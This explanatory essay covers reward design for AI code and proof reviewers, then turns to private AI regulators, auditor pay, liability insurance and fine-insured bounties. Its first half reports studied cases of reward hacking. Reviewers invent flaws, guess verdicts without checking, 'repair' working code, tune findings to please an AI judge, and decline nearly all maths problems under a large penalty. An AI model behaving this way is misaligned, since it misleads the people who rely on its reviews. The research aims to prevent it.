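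A company could pay some red-teamers by the hour to test what its bounties don't cover. If they found many serious failures, the company would have evidence that the scope of its bounties was too narrow. It can't get that evidence by counting the reports it rewards.

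## AI reviewers trained by reward to find faults

An AI reviewer has no use for money, but its developers can reward it during training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several reviews of the same case, and a program, a person or another model scores each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make reviews like the high-scoring ones more likely and reviews like the low-scoring ones less likely. A clinician at a WISeR company can resist the company's interest in refusals, but training changes the AI reviewer's own tendencies, and the change remains after the rewards stop.

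### Invented flaws that cost nothing

Suppose a reviewer notices five possible flaws in a program, with chances of being real of 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 2%. It earns +1 for each reported flaw that a judge accepts, and the judge is always right. If rejected reports carry no penalty, reporting even the 2% flaw raises the expected reward, so training favours reporting all five.

If the reviewer instead loses λ for each invented flaw, a suspected flaw with probability p of being real is worth reporting only when the expected reward, p − (1 − p)·λ, is above zero. This requires p to exceed λ/(1 + λ).

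| Cost of an invented flaw | Flaws worth reporting | Real flaws reported, on average | Invented flaws reported, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.92 | 3.08 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

This penalty works without appeals, because the judge checks every reported flaw.

Developers can also have the reviewer give a probability for each possible flaw and score it with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a real flaw, 0 for an invented one). If a flaw has a 30% chance of being real, a reviewer that states 30% loses 0.21 on average, compared with 0.30 for stating 0% and 0.57 for stating 90%. Stating the true probability always gives the smallest average loss. The client can then choose a flagging threshold without retraining the model. Damani and colleagues have added a Brier score to a reward for correct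 answers, as Bottman and Oblomkov note in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026).

All of these rewards depend on a judge that can tell real flaws from invented ones.

### OpenAI's critics in 2024

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained an OpenAI model called CriticGPT to criticise code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

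Because the contractors knew which bug a critique should mention, they could easily tell when a critique missed it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably because people agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for. But contractors still had to judge whether the other problems in a critique were real, so the method measured missed bugs more reliably than invented ones.

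CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The humans came from the same pool of contractors, had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, and spent about 50 minutes on a typical review. McAleese and colleagues think the humans caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

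The preference for CriticGPT was weaker, at 63%, on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. The paper's abstract describes this as a preference over human critiques, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes it as a preference over ChatGPT's critiques.

The models invented problems and nitpicked much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, but the researchers still called its rate "quite high". Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments, and their critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, their critiques also covered more of the serious problems than those of people working alone.

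Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs and also contained more inventions. To control the balance, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest total of

reward-model score + bonus × number of problems highlighted.

The bonus raises a critique's score by a set amount for each problem it reports, and a developer can change that amount after training. If a critique that reports two problems scores 3 before the bonus and one that reports six scores 2, the longer one wins once the bonus exceeds 0.25 per problem. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting was best for improving ChatGPT, because testing each one would have required its own expensive round of data collection and training.

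Without the search and bonus, CriticGPT's critiques of ChatGPT's own mistakes were more precise than ChatGPT's but less complete. This was partly because CriticGPT was trained with less computing power, and probably also because the contractors were told to favour accurate, concise critiques without nitpicks.

### The same model under different rewards

The clearest evidence on the size of the reward comes from Bottman and Oblomkov, who trained copies of the same small coding model with different rewards. The model had to call each program correct or buggy, and half the programs were correct. Calling a program correct always earned 0.3, even if it had a bug. Calling it buggy earned more, but only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed. If the model wrongly flagged a correct program, it therefore got nothing instead of 0.3.

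Before training, the model's counterexamples for buggy programs worked 73.5% of the time. At that rate, flagging a program scores higher on average than passing it if the chance of a bug exceeds 0.3/(0.735 × reward), the break-even chance in the table.

| Reward for a proven bug | Break-even chance of a bug | Buggy programs flagged | Correct programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 20% |
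| 0.39 | over 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.51 | 80% | 39% | 3% |
| 0.82 | 50% | 74% | 21% |
| 1.23 | 33% | 93% | 55% |

At the lowest reward shown, the model stopped flagging anything. At the highest reward, it missed few bugs but flagged more than half of the correct programs. A second model followed the same pattern, flagging 48% of correct programs at the highest reward.

A reviewer that weighed its chances of earning the reward would also flag more as the reward rose. Bottman and Oblomkov add a cause specific to training. An adjustment that makes the answer "buggy" more likely on one program also makes it more likely on others, including correct ones. Their code results come from small models, with one training run at each rate, so the exact figures may not hold for larger systems.

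A reviewer that has stopped flagging may still be able to recognise violations. In a parallel experiment on logic problems, low rewards also made a model stop flagging, but a simple classifier using the model's internal activity could still separate violations from acceptable cases almost perfectly.

Very large penalties can have the same effect. Bottman and Oblomkov gave a model +1 for a correct answer to a school maths problem, nothing for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of about 9.4, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right is above 90%, so the model should have declined only the hard problems. But after training it declined at least 99% of the problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

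Missed violations can carry a penalty too. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained Arbiter, an AI reviewer of programs written for coding contests. In two otherwise matched runs, they either did or did not deduct 0.5 for passing a faulty program. They then tested both versions on 630 difficult programs, 420 of them faulty. Their percentages imply these counts:

| | No penalty | Penalty of 0.5 for a miss |
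|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs passed | 46 | 31 |
| Correct programs flagged | 49 | 78 |
| Share of flags that were right | 88% | 83% |

The penalty prevented 15 misses and added 29 wrong flags, so it was worthwhile only if a miss did at least about twice as much harm as a wrong flag. Deng and colleagues left the penalty out of the final Arbiter.

### Paying for evidence

A reward can also make a reviewer more skilled, which can reduce both errors at once. On the logic problems, Bottman and Oblomkov compared a reward for flags whose evidence passed a check with one given at random at the same average rate. At rewards high enough to keep the model flagging, the share of flags with valid evidence rose from 77% to 86% or 87% when the reward depended on the check, but stayed at 77% with random rewards. The added skill also let the researchers lower the reward later. A model trained first on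 valid evidence alone still flagged 78% to 82% of violations after a switch to a low reward, while models that had the low reward throughout ended at 20% to 47%.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) also reports fewer errors of both kinds, in coding agents trained to write tests that check proposed repairs. With a reward only for correct code, the agents passed 22% of bad repairs and rejected 26% of good ones. Adding rewards for test quality lowered these rates to 12.6% and 20%. In another comparison, shuffling the credit among the individual checks in a test, while keeping the total the same, lowered the agents' precision from 41.7% to 31.5%.

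When the reward covers only the verdict, a reviewer can earn it by guessing. Deng and colleagues trained a model this way on programs of which 85% were faulty. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate test programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model's use of its testing tools fell from 4.9 times per program to less than once. It could earn reward by guessing that a program was faulty instead of examining it, just as a reviewer can by passing everything when violations are rare.

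The final reward gave Arbiter only 0.05 for correctly calling a program faulty and 0.75 for an input that made the program fail. Smaller amounts for intermediate steps and the type of failure brought the total to 1. Correctly passing a program also earned 1, with no evidence required, because no test can prove a program free of bugs. Training raised the share of faulty programs that Arbiter could break from 41% to 63%. When Arbiter later reviewed programs by one OpenAI model, it wrongly flagged 2.8% of the correct ones and passed 9.7% of the faulty ones. On programs by Qwen, a Chinese model, the rates were 3.6% and 2.7%.

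A working counterexample is a useful indirect check on the reviewer's explanation of a fault, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is correct. Three experienced programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's explanations and judged 83% correct. In more than half of the incorrect ones, Arbiter reported a bug in a program that had received full marks. Among explanations that came with a counterexample, the counterexample worked for 72% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones.

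A poorly chosen reward can also encourage a model to "repair" code that works. *PreciseCoder* (2026) trained models to debug programs. When they were rewarded only for passing automated tests, the share of correct programs that the smallest model left alone fell from 31% to 19%, and the largest model's share fell from 31% to 27%. With a different reward, the shares were 48% and 46%, although the training data contained no correct code. Models that made more precise repairs to buggy programs also tended to leave correct ones alone.

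### Right verdicts for invented reasons

Reviewers of mathematical proofs usually can't produce a counterexample that a computer can run. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first rewarded a proof reviewer for giving the same score as human experts, from 0 for a fatally flawed proof to 1 for a complete one. They noticed that the reviewer could earn the full reward by correctly scoring a flawed proof at 0, even if it invented the flaw it cited.

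They closed this loophole by training a second model to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score. The reviewer's reward became the accuracy of its score multiplied by the second model's rating of its reasons, so a correct score of 0 for an entirely invented reason earns nothing. The average rating of its reasons rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before.

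The same second model produced that rating, so the reviewer may partly have learned what that model rates highly. Shao and colleagues have some independent, but only indirect, evidence that the reviewer rarely invents flaws. They used the reviewer to train a model that writes proofs, and human experts gave that model's best answers 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult university mathematics contest.

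Other teams give partial credit for reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a reward of 1, 0.75 or 0.5 for a correct verdict, depending on how well the reasons match the experts', and nothing for a wrong verdict. A reviewer that guesses the right verdict and invents a reason may therefore still earn 0.5. *FAPO* (2025) describes a reward that rises as the reviewer points closer to the real error. The paper also reports that many existing models caught most solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, but raised many false alarms.

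### OpenAI's deployed code reviewer

By October 2025 OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Its developers chose to miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because they expected programmers to stop using a noisy reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, express the value of a comment as

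p × S − V − (1 − p) × F,

where p is the chance that the comment is right, S is the cost that a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it and F is the further damage from a false alarm. The reviewer should comment when p exceeds (V + F)/(S + F). Suppose checking takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A bug that would cost an hour is worth reporting at a probability of 21%, but one that would cost 15 minutes only at 60%. A flat reward per bug would ignore that difference.

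Programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is at best a rough measure of precision, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment about a small problem or accept a wrong one to avoid the trouble of checking it. Programmers also often make the changes with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which uses the same underlying model as the reviewer. The developers measured missed bugs using problems that people had already confirmed, so the figures exclude bugs that nobody found.

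OpenAI instead accepts more false alarms, to catch more mistakes, in the automatic checks it uses to train code-writing models. These alarms affect the model in training but don't interrupt a programmer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy such a checker may write overly cautious code, so they train the deployed reviewer separately.

### When the judge can be persuaded

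No program can test for many flaws, such as a weak argument in a research plan, so the reward has to depend on the opinion of a judge, either a person or another model. Suppose a reviewer earns +1 when the judge accepts a flaw and −1 when the judge rejects it. If the judge is right 90% of the time, a real flaw earns 0.8 on average and an invented one loses 0.8. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, the averages shrink to +0.2 and −0.2. Invented flaws earn a positive average reward once the judge accepts more than 50% of them. Persuasive wording would have to raise acceptance from 10% to reach that level with the better judge, but only from 40% with the worse one.

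An accuracy of 60% is realistic for an AI judge of research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The margin of error was about 10 percentage points. Other researchers would have agreed an estimated 77% of the time. The test didn't ask models to find flaws, but a judge that can't tell which proposal is better will probably struggle to decide whether an objection to one is serious.

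Human judges are unreliable too. Researchers' estimated agreement on the proposals was only 53% before they discussed them in pairs. It rose to 68% afterward, counting only judgments they felt strongly about. Some had misread a proposal the first time.

A reviewer trained against an AI judge could also learn to report the kinds of flaws that judge tends to approve, whether or not they are real. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's Astra was good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

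Adding more AI judges may not help if they all find the same claim plausible. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents all agreed that there was a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, even though some of them had been told to attack the claim. A single practical test showed that the vulnerability did not exist.

A judge's mistakes can also train a reviewer to miss real violations. In *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (2026), an AI critic marked some of the findings from automatic bug detectors as false alarms, and an AI agent rewrote the detectors to stop reporting those findings. Of the 665 findings removed, 97 were real vulnerabilities. The critic was still useful overall, because the findings it marked were more likely than others to be false alarms.

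Some evidence suggests that persuasion can help a judge. McAleese and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately after debates between more persuasive models. But a debater's opponent can expose a false argument, and a lone reviewer usually has no opponent. CriticGPT had none when OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read its critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. When a second person rated answers that had been called flawless without seeing a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. Much of the gap probably comes from real problems that the first rater missed, but some could come from invented problems that convinced readers.

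Developers could test whether the judge rewards invented flaws by mixing deliberately false but well-written critiques with genuine ones and recording how often the judge accepts each kind. This would complement OpenAI's use of inserted bugs, which tested whether critics missed real flaws.

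## Licensed private regulators paid for catching unsafe AI

AI companies set the rewards for the reviewers they train, but few people would trust them to set the pay of those who review the companies. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that private firms licensed by a government do the reviewing. They start from two weaknesses in current AI policy. Legislatures can't turn their goals into technical requirements as fast as the technology changes. Industry bodies can write such requirements, but voters can't hold them to account for the value judgments involved, such as what counts as discrimination by a hiring program.

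Hadfield and Clark propose that a government decide what outcome it wants and license several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each AI developer must buy the services of one of these regulators, but can choose which one and switch later. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they don't compete on how well they protect the public, because any regulator that misses the government's targets can lose its licence.

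For example, a government might want to stop people from using AI models to make biological weapons. It would require every leading developer to have a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm by a set date. It would also appoint experts to license firms whose tests justify high confidence that a model can't help an attacker, and to keep re-examining those firms.

A developer choosing its regulator has reason to prefer a lenient one, so the scheme depends heavily on the threat that lenient regulators will lose their licences. That threat is credible where the government can count failures, such as accidents involving self-driving cars. It is weaker for biological weapons, where waiting for failures is too dangerous. Clark also works for Anthropic, which would have to buy these regulators' services.

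### The players and their choices

A thorough regulator needs expensive staff and tools, and may lose business to a cheaper rival that finds nothing. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model of 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies to study how a government could pay the regulators to be thorough.

Each regulator moves first and chooses to be careful or lax. A careful regulator detects an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a lax one never does. Careful work costs more than developers will pay, so without government money a careful regulator loses 1 unit per company, while a lax one breaks even.

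The companies see how much effort their regulator makes, then choose to be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a careful regulator. They race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. In the main example, an unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% chance of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. An unsafe company that the regulator catches has to slow to half the speed of a safe one.

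Under a lax regulator, companies cut corners because a safe company loses the race to an unsafe rival. Two safe companies average 49 units each and two unsafe ones average 30, but a safe company with an unsafe rival averages −1. Under a careful regulator, safety is the better choice whatever the rival does. A safe company with an unsafe rival averages 39, while two unsafe companies average about 25 each.

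Strategies spread by imitation. Occasionally, a regulator or company compares its earnings with those of a random peer. It has a 50% chance of copying the peer if they earn the same, and about a 90% chance if the peer earns one standard deviation more. Very rarely, someone tries a new strategy, which either dies out or takes over the whole group before anyone tries another. A strategy that pays no better than the old one has a 1 in 50 chance of taking over. Bova and colleagues calculate the share of time each combination of strategies prevails in the long run.

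### Why the bounty fails

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay private regulators. Under Bounty Incentives, a regulator receives a sum g only when it catches an unsafe company. Under Vigilant Incentives, every regulator receives g but has to give it back if it misses an unsafe company. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), the later journal version, calls the regulators auditors and renames Bounty Incentives "Adversarial Incentives". The table shows what a regulator earns per company when g is 1.2.

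| What the companies do | Bounty, careful | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

Under the bounty, being lax always pays better. When a careful regulator deters its companies from being unsafe, it has nobody to catch, so it earns no bounty and loses everything it invested in detection. It sees lax regulators doing better and copies them. Companies that were safe only because of the careful regulator then become unsafe again, and nobody catches them. In the simulations, regulators stopped investing in detection and companies behaved as if there were no regulators.

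The example is a poor test of that explanation, though, because its bounty is too small. Even if every company is unsafe, a careful regulator earns 60% of 1.2, or 0.72, which doesn't cover its cost of 1. The bounty would have to exceed 1.67 to cover that cost. With a bounty of 2, a careful regulator makes a profit of 0.2 while companies are unsafe, but once they respond to its efforts by becoming safe, it loses 1 however large the bounty is. Bova et al. conclude that spending more on bounties would not reduce the risk.

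Buechel and Muehlheusser's monitor also earns less as it deters more offences, so it deliberately holds back so that people keep offending. The regulators in this model, by contrast, don't plan ahead and only abandon a strategy once it has stopped paying.

Vigilant Incentives work better because a careful regulator still gets paid when it has nothing to report. If lax regulators detect nothing, g has to exceed 1, the extra cost of careful work. If they detect half of unsafe companies, g has to exceed 1.33, because a lax regulator then sometimes keeps the money. In the simulations, many regulators became careful, though not all, and unsafe behaviour fell but did not disappear. When companies are always safe, a lax regulator earns 1.20 and a careful one 0.20, so regulators become lax until unsafe companies return.

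A government can't easily get the benefits of both by mixing them. When Bova et al. paid 20% of the money as bounties, the careful regulators disappeared. A 10% share did less damage.

### What the result depends on

The bounty fails because companies can see how careful their regulator is before they decide how to behave. If they couldn't, some would behave unsafely in the hope that their regulator was lax, and a careful regulator would still catch them. Being careful would cover its costs as long as the share of unsafe companies was above 1/(0.6 × g), where g is the bounty. That threshold is 83% for a bounty of 2 but 17% for a bounty of 10, so a larger bounty could reduce unsafe behaviour after all. AI developers probably know a lot about how thorough their auditors are, since they have to give the auditors access to staff and models. They may know less about surprise tests of models already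 on the market.

Vigilant Incentives depend on a different assumption, that the government eventually discovers what a regulator missed. If it discovers only a share d of these misses, a lax regulator often keeps its payment, and careful work pays better only when g × d is more than 1. With g at 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83% of misses. If it discovered only a quarter, g would have to be more than 4. Bova and colleagues accept that the government must monitor AI companies itself. For rare disasters, it would need to test for misses before any harm occurred, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to buy from private regulators.

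The model assumes that regulators never wrongly flag a safe company, so its bounty avoids the main danger of pay per finding. In their discussion, Bova et al. warn that auditors could fake or exaggerate unsafe behaviour, and would be most tempted to when companies were safe. Suppose a lax regulator accuses a safe company and the accusation stands 40% of the time. At a bounty of 1.2, it earns 0.48 on average without investing in detection, while a careful regulator loses 0.28 on companies that really are unsafe. Companies would also have less reason to be safe if safety didn't protect them from accusations.

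Vigilant pay also biases regulators towards flagging, because a regulator loses its fee if the government discovers a miss but isn't penalised for a false accusation. Suppose the fee is 100, a flag costs 10 to make and the government discovers half of all misses. Passing a company with a probability p of being unsafe costs the regulator 50 × p on average, so it should flag any company more than 20% likely to be unsafe. Vigilant pay is still better than a bounty with only a clawback. To raise the threshold, the government would have to charge for wrong flags as well.

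Bova and colleagues consider a related problem, which they call overregulation. If the risk of disaster is low and safety rules slow companies a great deal, society may be better off if some companies ignore the rules. A regulator that catches such a company applies the rule correctly but does harm. In the model, a government that inspects companies directly prevents more unsafe behaviour than private regulators do, but it also overregulates more, because it keeps inspecting where private regulators would give up. Overregulation is less of a concern if an AI catastrophe could harm people outside the industry, and the model's results shift accordingly.

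The model also assigns each company a regulator, although in Hadfield and Clark's scheme the company picks one, and it leaves out collusion. Vigilant Incentives reduce risk less with ten AI companies, which is closer to the real number, than with 50. Nobody has tested either kind of pay on real AI auditors, so the model mainly shows that a bounty can fail through its own success, not how often it would.

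### Who pays AI auditors now

No government yet pays AI auditors in either of these ways. Hadfield and Clark describe developers moving from purely internal testing to hiring outside consulting firms or groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which study dangerous behaviour in AI models. Charitable donations have also helped pay for independent assessments. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls this money unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. A shared fund would weaken the tie between an auditor and the company it examines, much as the central pool did in Gujarat, but the industry would still provide the money.

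Illinois passed the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers, and the governor signed it in July 2026. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the most computing-intensive models. From 2028 they must hire an auditor every year, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, sets these rules for the relationship:

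- The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it.
- Neither may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may not make any payment, or its amount, depend on the results of the audit.
- The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models.

Under the ban on result-based pay, a developer can't offer its auditor a bonus for a clean report. It also can't pay the auditor per violation found, even if it wants a harsh examination. But the ban applies to payments by the developer and doesn't mention a bonus from the state, so its wording would not rule out Bova and colleagues' bounty.

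An auditor paid a fixed fee can still lose future work by writing a critical report. Suppose an auditor expects $3 million in profit from future audits of the same developer, and a critical report would lower its chance of keeping that work from 90% to 50%. The report would cost the auditor $1.2 million in expected profit. The Act does not assign auditors, limit how many years they can serve a developer or restrict developers from replacing them. Its fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to developers, not to auditors who miss something. The experiment in Gujarat found widespread false reports under similar conditions.

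Publicity may help keep auditors honest. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and a summary within 30 days, and the state can ask to see more. The report must describe any material departures from the Act's requirements, list the people who worked on it and carry the lead auditor's signature. An auditor that approved a developer shortly before a public failure would suffer for it, though possibly years later.

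The Act also defines violations narrowly. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which mostly means writing, publishing and following its own safety framework. A developer could therefore pass the audit with a dangerous model by following a weak framework. Hadfield and Clark's regulators would instead be accountable for achieving an outcome that the government had set.

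Even so, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained during the debate that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then added rules on who could do the work, but TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations". If TechNet is right, that is a further reason to keep auditors' pay separate from their results, because a biased judgment is harder to expose when the standard is vague.

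Other proposals come closer to Hadfield and Clark's. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations". These would evaluate whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, according to Fortune (2026). Connecticut has created a pilot that may approve up to five such organizations. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. A California bill that would have given certified developers protection from lawsuits failed this year. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under all these schemes developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them.

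A legal shield makes that conflict worse. If a certificate could save a developer $100 million in damages, the developer would pay a high fixed fee to whichever organization seemed most likely to grant one.

### The ban on contingent fees in financial audit

The Illinois rule resembles a long-standing US securities rule, under which an accountant who accepts a contingent fee from an audit client no longer counts as independent. A fee is contingent if it is due only when the work produces a particular finding or result, or if its amount depends on the result. The rule covers fees for other services to the same client as well as for the audit.

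A company pays for its audit, but investors and lenders use it to decide whether to trust the company's accounts. Tying the auditor's fee to its findings would make the audit less useful to them. If the auditor earned more for a clean report, it would share management's interest in overlooking errors. If it were paid for each error it found, it would be biased towards reporting errors, and investors would have to guess which ones mattered.

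Medicare could defend its contingency fees on the grounds that a recovery auditor works for the party that lost the money and sends its report to an agency with an appeals process. Nobody takes a lack of denied claims as certifying that a hospital bills honestly. An auditor whose clean report reassures the public has a different job, and a bonus for findings would undermine it. The accounting rules still allow some result-based pay, since their definition of a contingent fee excludes fees that courts or other public authorities set.

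Clients still chose their own auditors after contingent fees were banned. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required a committee of directors independent of management to choose the auditor. It also made lead audit partners hand over a client after five years and created a public board that inspects audit firms and can punish them for poor work. Of these protections, the inspections matter most for violations that auditors miss, because someone other than the client rereads part of the auditor's work. Illinois has copied the ban on contingent fees but none of these protections.

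### Insurers who lose money when harm occurs

The Institute for Law & AI proposes compulsory liability insurance in place of auditors hired by developers. The insurer collects a premium in advance and pays if the developer's AI does harm, so a careless assessment costs the insurer its own money.

Suppose an insurer covers a developer for $1 billion and can reduce the yearly chance of a full payout from 1% to 0.5% by requiring better security. This would save the insurer $5 million a year on average, so it has reason to spend up to that amount on inspections and advice. An auditor on a fixed fee gains nothing directly from the same improvement. An insurer can also respond to moderate doubts by raising the premium, while a certifier has to either pass the developer or flag it.

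According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), insurers have helped to reduce some risks by enforcing private safety codes, paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter rules. But they have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged clients to comply only superficially or hide information. Insurance can also make clients less careful, since the insurer will pay for an accident. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that insurance reduces harm only where the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

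An insurer can be too lenient or too strict, depending on how its costs compare with everyone else's. If the accident in the example would do $50 billion of damage, halving its probability is worth $250 million a year to society but saves the insurer only $5 million, because its liability stops at $1 billion. It will therefore be too lenient about the worst disasters. In other cases it can be too strict. If it refuses a developer whose actual risk is 1% and who would have paid a premium of $15 million, it gives up an average profit of $5 million, but where insurance is compulsory the developer may have to stop work.

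An insurer also gets little feedback when disasters are rare. If the yearly chance of a payout is 1%, an insurer that never inspects anything has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a claim. In the meantime, it can charge less than a competitor that pays for inspections.

Trout therefore doubts that an ordinary insurance market would be enough. Trout thinks a single specialised insurer would work better, preferably one owned by its policyholders, covering a few major developers for catastrophic risks only. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have reason to demand strict inspections of its rivals. Governments would have to require the cover and stop each developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer of its own. This is nearly the reverse of Hadfield and Clark's plan, which relies on competition to make private regulators better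 and cheaper.

Some losses are too large for any private insurer. For these, Trout (2024) proposes a government programme that would charge developers a fee for each large training run. The fee would be based on the run's risk and probably calculated from the computing power used. The government would have to price the risk, and officials don't lose their own money when they get it wrong.

Sceptics doubt that insurers could do the job soon. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers often can't see which models a client uses or whether its claimed safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never built a way to verify clients' security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that several large insurers have asked regulators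 for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by AI. But that evidence mostly concerns businesses that use AI. A law that forced a few developers to accept inspections as a condition of cover could give an insurer much better information.

Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability. If victims can't make a developer pay for the harm it causes, its liability insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to inspect. The legal shields in some proposals for private regulators would therefore weaken insurers' incentive to inspect.

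An insurer would still need auditors to examine the models, and could hire the same ones that developers hire now. It could pay them a fixed fee and have a second team repeat some of their tests. Unlike a developer, the insurer would lose money if its auditors missed a serious danger, so it would have much less reason to reward them for a clean report.

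## Rewards funded by fines for reporting dangerous AI development

An insurer that covers an AI developer mostly sees what the developer agrees to show it. A scheme called the fine-insured bounty would reward anyone, inside the company or outside it, who proves in court that someone broke the law. The economist Robin Hanson proposed it for nearly all crime in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. The law would set a fine and a bounty for each offence. The offender's insurer would pay the fine, and the private "bounty hunter" who won the conviction would receive the bounty. Everyone would have to carry enough insurance to cover their fines, so an offender could not escape a fine by having no money.

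The online essay *Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent* gives an example in which Arkansas fines anyone who tries to advance AI $1,000 and pays the money to whoever reported them. The essay calls its proposal a "hare-brained scheme", but the website Extinction Bounties has a more detailed version.

Robin Hanson would set each fine at roughly the harm an offence does divided by the chance of catching the offender. On the Extinction Bounties website, *How large should an extinction bounty be?* applies this formula to human extinction. At $10 million per life and 8.2 billion lives, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected harm of $82 billion. No researcher could pay that, so the website proposes about $1 million, which hunters could claim again for each person and each day that the work continued.

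### From a tip to a payment

Suppose a law bans large training runs without a licence. The fine is $50 million and the bounty is $10 million, as in an example from Extinction Bounties' *The Catches*. A contractor at a data centre notices a run that seems to be unlicensed and sells the evidence to a professional bounty hunter. The hunter spends $200,000 investigating the case and taking it to court, and the lab's insurer spends $2 million on the defence.

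| Verdict | Hunter | Lab and its insurer | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty lab convicted | Gains $9.8 million | Lose $52 million | Government gains $40 million, and the run stops |
| Innocent lab convicted | Gains $9.8 million | Lose $52 million | Government gains $40 million, and lawful work stops |
| Innocent lab acquitted | Loses $200,000 | Lose $2 million | The court loses time |
| Guilty lab acquitted | Loses $200,000 | Lose $2 million | The public remains at risk |

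The hunter and the government gain as much from a wrongful conviction as from a correct one. The insurer bears most of the cost at first, then recovers it by raising premiums, including for labs that nobody has accused. If no hunter pursues a real violation, the public bears the risk and the hunters lose nothing.

### What a failed accusation costs

Extinction Bounties argues that paying hunters only on conviction "strongly discourages completely baseless claims". In this example it does, because the hunter would lose $200,000 on a hopeless case. But the hunter profits on average from bringing cases with more than a 2% chance of success. If a hunter brings 100 cases against innocent labs, each with a 3% chance of conviction, the hunter spends $20 million and collects $30 million on average. The labs and their insurers lose $350 million, most of it on successful defences.

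A larger bounty makes weaker cases worth bringing. With a bounty of $100 million, the hunter needs only a 1 in 500 chance of winning. If the hunter could collect $1 million per person per day, a case against a lab with 100 staff over 30 days would be worth $3 billion, and a 1 in 15,000 chance would be enough.

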